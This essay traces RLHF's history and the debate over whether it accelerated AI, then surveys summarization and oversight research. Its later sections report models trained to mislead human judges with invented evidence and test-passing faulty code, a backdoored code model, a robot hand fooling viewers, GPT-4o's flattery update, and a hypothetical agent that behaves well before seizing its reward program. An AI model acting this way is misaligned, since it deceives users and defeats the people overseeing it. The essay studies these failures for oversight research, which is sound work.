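Academic researchers had also been training language programs on human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues cite nine papers on tasks such as dialogue, translation and story writing, most of them from 2018 to 2020. Florian Böhm and colleagues applied the idea to summaries in 2019, the same year OpenAI produced its models that summarized mostly by copying.

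The idea would therefore have survived without OpenAI's safety team. But academic groups could not train a model as large as GPT-3, so the idea needed a supporter at one of the few companies that could. The Reddit paper's reviewers doubted that most researchers could afford even the experiment in that paper.

Christiano argued that Schulman, who was already at OpenAI, would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". He said Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, had similar taste in research, and would have moved to language models after GPT-3 whether or not RLHF existed. Habryka was unimpressed by this example because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He guessed that Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialize AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations that Christiano had not influenced.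 Christiano replied that Schulman liked to make useful things and probably wouldn't have been put off.

They were imagining different alternatives to what happened. If the summarization team alone had been missing, Schulman would still have been at OpenAI with PPO, GPT-3 and the 2017 paper, and he would quite plausibly have combined them. Habryka was imagining a world in which people worried about AI had persuaded one another to avoid commercially useful work. Imagining that world is a sensible way to decide what safety researchers should do as a group, but it exaggerates any one team's effect.

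Christiano also expected RLHF to become easier. Better models would need fewer human judgments, and a company might eventually be able to ask a model which answer people would prefer, without collecting new data. He thought that if companies never adopted RLHF, it would be because something cruder worked just as well, not because nobody had tried it. In *Paul Christiano*, an October 2023 interview with Patel, he called his own work on RLHF "mostly a case of acceleration".

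That is a reply to the claim that the industry would never have had RLHF without him, but few of his critics make that claim. It doesn't settle how much later the industry would have had it.

### Google's unreleased chatbot

Google is the company most likely to have built something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not. Google engineers had invented the transformer, and its LaMDA system conversed well enough that in 2022 one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, came to believe it was sentient. The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch* reports that Pichai, Google's chief executive, now describes the system Lemoine was talking to as an early version of ChatGPT.

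In an April 2026 podcast interview, Pichai explained why Google had held LaMDA back. According to PPC Land, he said the internal version he saw had been "a lot more toxic", and that Google, after years of measuring the quality of its search results, may have had a higher standard for releasing products.

This poses a problem for Christiano's argument. Google had a strong model, plenty of money and no need of OpenAI's safety team, but it was struggling with a problem that RLHF helps to solve. That doesn't show that Google needed RLHF, since it could have improved LaMDA in other ways. Google also had more to lose than OpenAI if a chatbot embarrassed it.

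Pichai has made several guesses about when Google would have launched a chatbot if OpenAI had not. TechRepublic's *Google CEO says ChatGPT AI rival is coming* quotes him as saying in spring 2023 that Google had been working toward a release "and maybe timelines changed". He later said at the Dreamforce conference that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", but that it still had many problems, NDTV reported. In the 2026 interview he mentioned nine months, but did not make clear when they began. They would have ended in March 2023 if counted from June 2022, when the Lemoine affair became public, or at the end of August 2023 if counted from ChatGPT's launch.

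The shorter estimates are hard to believe, given how long Google took even when it was in a hurry. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* recalls newspaper reports that Google's management declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out, and that Pichai moved several teams to speed up AI development. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google published a demonstration of its chatbot, Bard, the same month, but Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Fortune (2023) reported that the share price of Google's parent company fell sharply.

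Google opened Bard to the public in March, almost four months after ChatGPT's release. In April, Meyer (2023) complained in *It's time for Sundar Pichai to step up and be more clear* that Pichai was still speaking only in general terms about adding such features to the main search engine. Without a competitor to catch, Google would probably have taken longer. Pichai also has an obvious reason to say that his company was nearly ready.

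### Claude stayed in the laboratory

Anthropic was further along. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out at least five months after that training.

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in early 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had worried a release would start an arms race and push other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". This account is flattering to Anthropic, but it is consistent with what the company wrote in March 2023, the month it released Claude.

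Claude is good evidence that OpenAI was not the only company able to make such a chatbot, but poor evidence that another company would have started the boom at about the same time. Anthropic said it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and ChatGPT had helped narrow it. One person who discussed the policy with Amodei in October 2022 understood that Anthropic would build leading models for research but wait for someone else to release comparable ones. Without ChatGPT, Anthropic might have kept waiting.

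Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, may have hastened OpenAI's. In a 2023 online discussion, a commenter gave a probability of about 30% to the theory that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because its employees had learned how good Claude was. Schulman traced ChatGPT to his team's earlier work on WebGPT, which explains ChatGPT's origin without Claude, though a rumor about Claude could still have affected the launch date.

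OpenAI was the most likely source of a replacement. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Christiano told Patel that if neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had attracted wide attention, there was a reasonable chance that GPT-4.5 would have. A company that wanted to sell a much better model would have had good reason to let people try it, though it might have been slower to offer it for free.

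### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka attributed $10 billion of extra investment to ChatGPT. He expected most of it to come from Google's decisions about its own budget and from investment in the rest of the industry, not from investment in OpenAI.

He thought the world was investing $200 billion to $500 billion in AI each year, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organizations and the rest to companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought that investment could change by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of the change depended on which products succeeded. The success of products could therefore account for a change of $50 billion to $125 billion. His figure of $10 billion was 8% to 20% of this amount, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product in years. He would not have found even 40% completely crazy.

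Christiano had accepted a 2% to 5% increase in total investment, but he thought it would bring human-level AI forward by only one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted a single year.

A simple calculation shows why the effect is so small. If investment doubles every year and ChatGPT permanently raises it by 2%, investment reaches any given level about a week and a half earlier. With a 5% increase, it does so a little under four weeks earlier. The time gained in AI progress itself would be shorter, because progress also depends on things that money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers.

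A single payment gains less time than a permanent increase in spending. When the industry spends $500 billion a year, $10 billion is about one week's spending. After annual spending has doubled twice, the same $10 billion is less than two days' spending.

Christiano then considered everything else ChatGPT might have changed and estimated that not releasing it would have delayed human-level AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

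| Change | Who estimated it | Effect on the arrival of human-level or similarly powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5% more investment in a single year | Christiano | Less than 1 week |
| 2–5% more investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |

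Most of the gap comes from Habryka's assumption about where the money would go. He expected much of it to go to people trying to build human-level AI, not to companies applying existing models, and he guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as effective. That alone would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten weeks. Habryka also thought that the first investments would attract more, and that there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He acknowledged that these numbers were uncertain. His multiplier came from an older guess that money for applications speeds up AI a tenth as much as money for research on human-level AI, and he said he had picked the one-tenth figure more or less at random.

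Another participant thought Habryka's totals were far too high. If four large technology companies each invested $50 billion a year in AI, and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries averaging $300,000, each could employ about 55,000 people on it, but their total workforces were only about 100,000 to 200,000. The participant guessed that the large companies would invest a combined $50 billion or so in 2023. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for startups gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is almost 7% of that. But if the industry was that much smaller, ChatGPT probably attracted less than $10 billion to it.

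Christiano attributed part of the disagreement to a difference in outlook that went beyond AI. He tends to think that a technology's development depends on fundamentals, while Habryka tends to give chance a larger role. In Christiano's view, people were bound to discover how good language models had become, and ChatGPT affected only when that happened. Habryka's view was that a sudden success could change which companies competed and how recklessly, and that those changes might last.

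### What the boom adds to these estimates

Christiano suggested measuring how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. Figures published since then show that this is a better measure.

Investors responded quickly. According to PitchBook figures cited by Meyer, the median value of startups working on generative AI rose from $42.5 million in 2022 to $90 million in early 2023, though the figures reflected very few deals. Spending on data centers and chips grew much more. According to PPC Land, Pichai said that Google's annual capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion, most of it now for AI.

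Suppose ChatGPT moved this whole rise forward by one month and changed nothing else. By the time its spending reached $180 billion a year, Google would have spent about $12.5 billion extra, which is one-twelfth of the difference between $180 billion and $30 billion. That extra spending by Google alone is more than Habryka's original estimate for the entire world.

Habryka's estimate of $10 billion therefore now looks low, even after he raised it by half. But this doesn't mean his estimate in weeks was also too low, because a one-month shift involves more dollars as the boom grows. Anyone who cites the huge sums now going into AI as a measure of the harm done by RLHF has to explain how much of that money would have arrived slightly later anyway.

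The remaining question is how long the public would have waited for another chatbot as impressive as ChatGPT, and how much of that delay would have lasted. Christiano told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year in 2023, it would probably make up half of that time later, or perhaps two-thirds, because researchers would find the remaining easy improvements faster. A third to a half of the delay would then be permanent.

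| What might have started the boom instead | Delay after ChatGPT | Permanent part of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in March 2023 | About 15 weeks | 5–7½ weeks |
| Google's chatbot, in late August 2023 | About 39 weeks | 13–20 weeks |

These figures are too high for the delays shown, because not all progress in AI had to wait for a popular chatbot. GPT-4 already existed when ChatGPT came out, and researchers at all the large companies would have kept working. PPC Land reports that Pichai considered the launch a less important sign of competition than how much better each version of GPT was at writing code, which engineers noticed more than other users did. If he is right, Google would have started to hurry before long even if the public had never heard of chatbots.

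The calculation may also leave out some of the harm, because it assumes that a later boom would have been the same, with the same companies. If ChatGPT brought in competitors who would otherwise have stayed out, the industry might keep moving faster for years.

Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is plausible if GPT-4 would have had a similar effect in March 2023 and most of the research would have continued in the meantime. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would require a much longer wait for the next impressive chatbot, or lasting damage from the race. Google and Anthropic both had chatbots in 2022 that they chose not to release, which gives some support to a longer wait, but OpenAI's having a better model almost ready is stronger evidence against it.

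### How much of this belongs to the summarization papers

Only part of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF. Habryka put that part at at least half, which works out at four to eight weeks or more. Christiano thought it was small but gave no number. If it was a tenth, his estimate of one to four weeks would shrink to between one and three days.

Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his own work on RLHF and on training early language models, but not his colleagues' work. He guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top 10, and that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Over four years, 0.3% is a little more than four days. He called these guesses wild, and he has a personal interest in the answer. His figure and Habryka's figures for ChatGPT could both be right, because many other people contributed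 to the chatbot.

Neither of them estimated the effect of the summarization papers separately, but that effect must be smaller than the effect of RLHF as a whole. Without those papers, OpenAI would still have had the 2017 method, the GPT-2 experiments, PPO and GPT-3, as well as paying customers whose instructions GPT-3 often failed to follow.

The team took about a year to get from models that mostly copied from the source text to ones that summarized Reddit posts well, and much of the improvement came from larger models and more careful labeling. A product team that started when OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 might also have needed about a year, perhaps less because it would have had more money and an immediate use for the results. It would then have had a working method by mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. OpenAI could have waited that long, since the InstructGPT models it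 sold did not use PPO until November 2022.

That schedule may be too optimistic. The early summarization models mostly copied sentences from the source text, which was discouraging, and a company that needed a product soon might have given up on RLHF and worked on better demonstrations instead. The InstructGPT team also benefited from people who had already made the major mistakes, and a team without that experience might have repeated them.

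The Reddit paper may therefore have brought a chatbot like ChatGPT forward by several months, or not at all. Any effect on the arrival of powerful AI was much smaller, because other companies were close behind and the industry would have made up some of the lost time. The book paper probably had almost no effect on the timing, since InstructGPT took so little from it.

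## What oversight research gained in return

Christiano had hoped that RLHF would lead to better ways of supervising AI, but this took longer than he expected. He said that debate and task decomposition needed models about a hundred times larger than Curie. OpenAI never published Curie's size, but outsiders have estimated it at about 7 billion parameters. If Christiano was measuring size in parameters, the methods needed a model with roughly 700 billion, four times as many as the largest model in the book experiment.

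Christiano found this the most compelling argument that the research had achieved little, since his team could have waited. If they had waited, though, they would have had less practice collecting human judgments, and would have learned later how mistakes build up when people judge summaries of summaries.

RLHF also worked for longer than some people had expected, which reduced the pressure to replace it. In an online discussion of GPT-4, one participant recalled thinking in 2019 that getting a model to behave that well might require debate or something like it, but ordinary RLHF had been enough. This participant argued that if RLHF kept working a little past human level, the resulting systems could help align their successors. Another participant was unsurprised by GPT-4 and expected RLHF to fail later, with systems that pursue goals, understand their own situation, and are too capable to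 fail by being obviously bad chatbots.

A third participant thought RLHF's success might be bad news, because companies had not needed to adopt methods designed to keep working as AI systems become more capable. Christiano had warned in 2017 that it is easy to overestimate how long a method without that property will work.

### Splitting books that a model can read whole

The book team's model could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Some models can now read a million, so Fu, Conde and colleagues could put each of 25 classics into a single prompt in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026). Splitting books would no longer be necessary if the old limit had been the only reason for it.

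But a model that can take in a whole book doesn't necessarily make good use of it. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize each book both from the full text and from memory, given only the title and author. The models usually judged the summaries from the full text more complete, but for a few books, including *Ulysses*, they often rated the ones from memory higher. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about novels and found that supplying the full text could work much better than searching for relevant passages, though most of the models still struggled with long texts.

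Summarizing summaries therefore remains common. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) describe it as a standard technique for texts over 100,000 tokens, but warn that it can amplify invented content. They got better results by giving the model relevant material from the original text while it combined the summaries. The book team had considered something similar for its labelers. *NexusSum* (2025), which divides the work among several AI agents, reports improvements of up to 30% on summaries of long stories.

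The best evidence for decomposition comes from a more flexible version of it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, kept the long text outside the model and gave the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model then wrote code to search the text, split it and send pieces to other copies of a language model, whereas in the book experiment a fixed program had decided where to split the text.

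On a test that required information from almost every line of a 131,000-token text, GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 by itself and 56 with this method. On a harder test, which required comparing pairs of items in a 32,000-token text, its score rose from 0.1 to 58. Both texts fitted within GPT-5's 272,000-token limit. Repeatedly summarizing the text, a common way to save space, scored 0.1 on the harder test. These results support the book team's suspicion that a model needs to be able to query the text.

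There is also a theoretical argument for recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that a model that can hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself and keep only the answer can solve problems for which an ordinary model would need an exponentially longer context.

So Christiano was right that decomposition would become powerful. But these experiments used it to make models more capable on tasks with known answers. They did not test whether it helps a person judge an answer that nobody can check.

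### What readers find in newer summaries

Checking whether book summaries have improved is expensive because somebody has to read the books. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 books had come out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Five models summarized each book, in pieces where necessary, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers checked each claim with the book at hand. Checking the five summaries of a book took about 11 hours, even though the reader had already read it.

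| Model | Longest piece read at once | Faithful claims | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 tokens | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 tokens | 78% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 tokens | 78% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 tokens | 72% | 13% | 11% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 tokens | 69% | 17% | 11% |

The readers could not verify the remaining claims. A typical summary by Claude 3 Opus contained about 23 claims, and about two were not fully faithful. Larger pieces of text did not obviously help. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did equally well with pieces of different sizes, though differences between the models may have affected the comparison.

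Many of the mistakes would have fooled someone who hadn't read the book. In one summary, a character was under pressure from his father to join the family business, when the father was actually bribing people to get his son the job he wanted. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims that the researchers analyzed required reasoning from indirect evidence. Readers also complained that the summaries left out important events and themes, and that even the best models gave too much space to the ending.

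The emphasis on endings persisted in newer models. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used another model to match each sentence to the chapters it described, and found that the nine models' summaries concentrated more on the ends of the novels than the human-written ones did. They gave the matching model one chapter at a time because a whole novel might have caused the same failures they were studying.

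In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers compare human-written summaries with those of five recent models across a wider range of material. The workers preferred the human summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for information and faithfulness, but summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence.

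In 2020 labelers preferred the models' summaries to the human ones, but those were TL;DRs that Reddit users had written quickly. The newer result suggests that a model can be better at sounding clear than at being right, which is a problem for any training method that rewards the general impression an output makes.

Book summaries have clearly improved since 2021, when even the best model's summary of a novel might describe a dead character as alive. But the underlying models are also far stronger, and none of these studies measured how much of the gain came from better human judgments, so better summaries don't necessarily mean that human oversight has improved.

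### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether RLHF improves a model's answers or only makes them look better. The researchers used tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who could see the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program, and could run it and write tests. Each group assessed answers that models gave to 250 questions before and after training with PPO, without knowing which answers came from the trained models.

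| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models were barely more accurate. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the difference comes from how convincing the wrong answers were. After training, the reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the simple tests that people tend to write. One of its faulty programs passed every test its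 judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

The judges spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the others, but 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setup, made more mistakes judging them. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people much less. This suggests the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

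The judges had little time, though. OpenAI's book labelers took about two and a half minutes to read 600 tokens. At that pace, a 5,000-token passage would take about 20 minutes, so judges with three minutes could not read it all. They had the text, as the Reddit labelers did, but in practice their position was closer to that of the book labelers.

Wen and colleagues also used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and the programming reward only imitated how people check code. The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF can make people worse at spotting mistakes, but not how often this happens with commercial models whose trainers have more time.

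More time doesn't always help people judge a model's output correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries of passages. It also describes a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, because on a flat screen this looked the same as reaching for it.

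### An update that flattered its users

One example from a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model praised users' bad ideas and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days.

OpenAI explained afterwards that a new reward based on users' ratings had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and it went ahead with the release.

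As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval went up while the answers got worse. Unlike paid labelers, the users had a personal reason to enjoy flattery. Casper and colleagues note that models flatter people even before any RLHF, and it is unclear how much RLHF adds. The case is therefore stronger evidence against using customers' approval as a reward than against RLHF in general.

Flattery is also easy to notice once millions of people encounter it, and OpenAI's users exposed the fault within days. They would have taken much longer to notice wrong answers that looked right. Five years after the Reddit experiment, OpenAI overruled a few experts who sensed that something was wrong, although the company had pioneered research on oversight and still relied partly on such judgments.

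### Hidden faults and realistic ones

Critics who say that RLHF hides problems can point to both cases. The programming model learned to avoid the errors people look for, and its remaining errors were harder to find. Wen and colleagues warned that developers might miss such a change, because they usually check a model by reading a few of its answers and are as easy to mislead as anyone else.

Christiano had replied that researchers can use weak judges to produce realistic failures and stronger judges to find them. Wen and colleagues did much the same, using hurried people as the weak judges and known answers instead of stronger judges.

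One of their results supports Christiano particularly well. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger, then shown that they could detect this from the model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the detector on their own programming model, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it, and the detector did little better than guessing. Researchers who had studied only deliberately trained models might have trusted the detector in cases like this one.

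But this benefit doesn't justify refining RLHF for commercial products, since researchers can produce failures like these with small, freely available models.

Christiano also hoped to study treacherous turns by giving weak AI systems a motive to behave well until they could overpower a weak overseer. A commenter under his defense of RLHF worried that the most informative experiments would also make AI more capable. The commenter imagined an agent that gets its reward from a program it could tamper with. Researchers punish any obvious tampering, then also reward the agent for exploring. The agent behaves well for a long time while it learns about its surroundings, then takes over the program in a single attempt. The researchers would learn something about treachery, but they would also show that rewarding exploration makes an agent more powerful.

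Christiano thought that studying several such cases in weak systems would teach researchers enough to deal with stronger ones. The commenter accepted that rewards for exploration were already well known, so this experiment would reveal little new about capabilities. The concern is more serious for an experiment that requires a new technique to make the agent misbehave.

### Help for the people who judge

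If people are easy to mislead, AI systems might help them judge better, which is the idea behind debate and recursive reward modeling. Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), drawing on the same set of reading questions as Wen and colleagues. Two models argued for different answers, and the judges could see only the parts of the passage that the models quoted. Human judges got 88% of the answers right, compared with 60% for people who had neither the passage nor a debate. This result is encouraging evidence that people can judge answers about a text they haven't read, at least when one side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes and the passage contains the answer.

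OpenAI researchers have also trained models to write critiques, which helped people to find more of the flaws in summaries and in computer code.

For books, an assistant would need to spot errors that someone who hadn't read the book would miss. Models were poor at this in 2024. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus an entire novel and a claim to check. It was the best checker they tried, but it scored only 58 out of 100 at identifying unfaithful claims, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

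Newer models do better. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could tell summaries with errors from sound ones, using texts of up to 100,000 tokens, mostly from Chinese novels and chapters of English books. On the longest texts, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 83% accuracy across the two kinds of summary, compared with 50% for guessing. That would help a person who hasn't read the book, but it would still miss many errors.

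The same experiment suggests why decomposition might suddenly start to work when models become good enough. The researchers had two models compare each summary with the novel, piece by piece, and counted a summary as sound only if every piece passed. On 64,000-token texts, this reduced DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 68% to 51% but raised GPT-5.2's from 81% to 83%. The researchers thought the weaker model's mistakes added up because checking piece by piece gave it more decisions to make.

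Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces and a summary has 20 pieces. If the mistakes are independent, the checker will reject 64% of sound summaries. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of pieces will reject only 18% of sound summaries. A moderate improvement on each piece can therefore make a useless method workable. This may partly explain why Christiano misjudged how large a model he needed.

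Researchers have also made progress on the book experiment's most obvious weakness, that people checking a higher-level summary couldn't see mistakes made in the summaries below it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, built a system that traces a claim in the final summary back through the earlier summaries to the original text. In the *Pride and Prejudice* case, it would look for the marriage proposal in the section summary, then in the passage summary, and finally in the novel, where the man is only asking for a dance. It should then identify the passage summary as the source of the mistake. The system detected unsupported claims better than the existing methods they compared it with, both on book summaries and on answers about the news. It relies on a language model for each check, so it can still make mistakes.

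Recursive summarization is also used in practical safety work. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic watches for misuse of a version of Claude that can operate a computer. Thousands of requests to click a button may be a scheme to defraud advertisers, even though a single request may be harmless. Claude summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, then summarizes hundreds of those summaries together, usually from the same user. The final report cites particular interactions so a person can check them.

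Anthropic's staff checked a sample of the single-interaction summaries against the original interactions. They judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether a user was doing harm. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention them. The reports on a user's overall behavior were harder to assess. Reviewers found them highly reliable but normally opened the original interactions only when a report already suggested a problem, so they were less likely to discover what the reports had missed.

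Sumers and colleagues said they had adapted earlier work on recursive summarization. Their method is close to what the book team hoped for, because it lets people supervise far more activity than they could read. But Anthropic uses it to find people who misuse a model, while the book team wanted human judgments good enough to train one.
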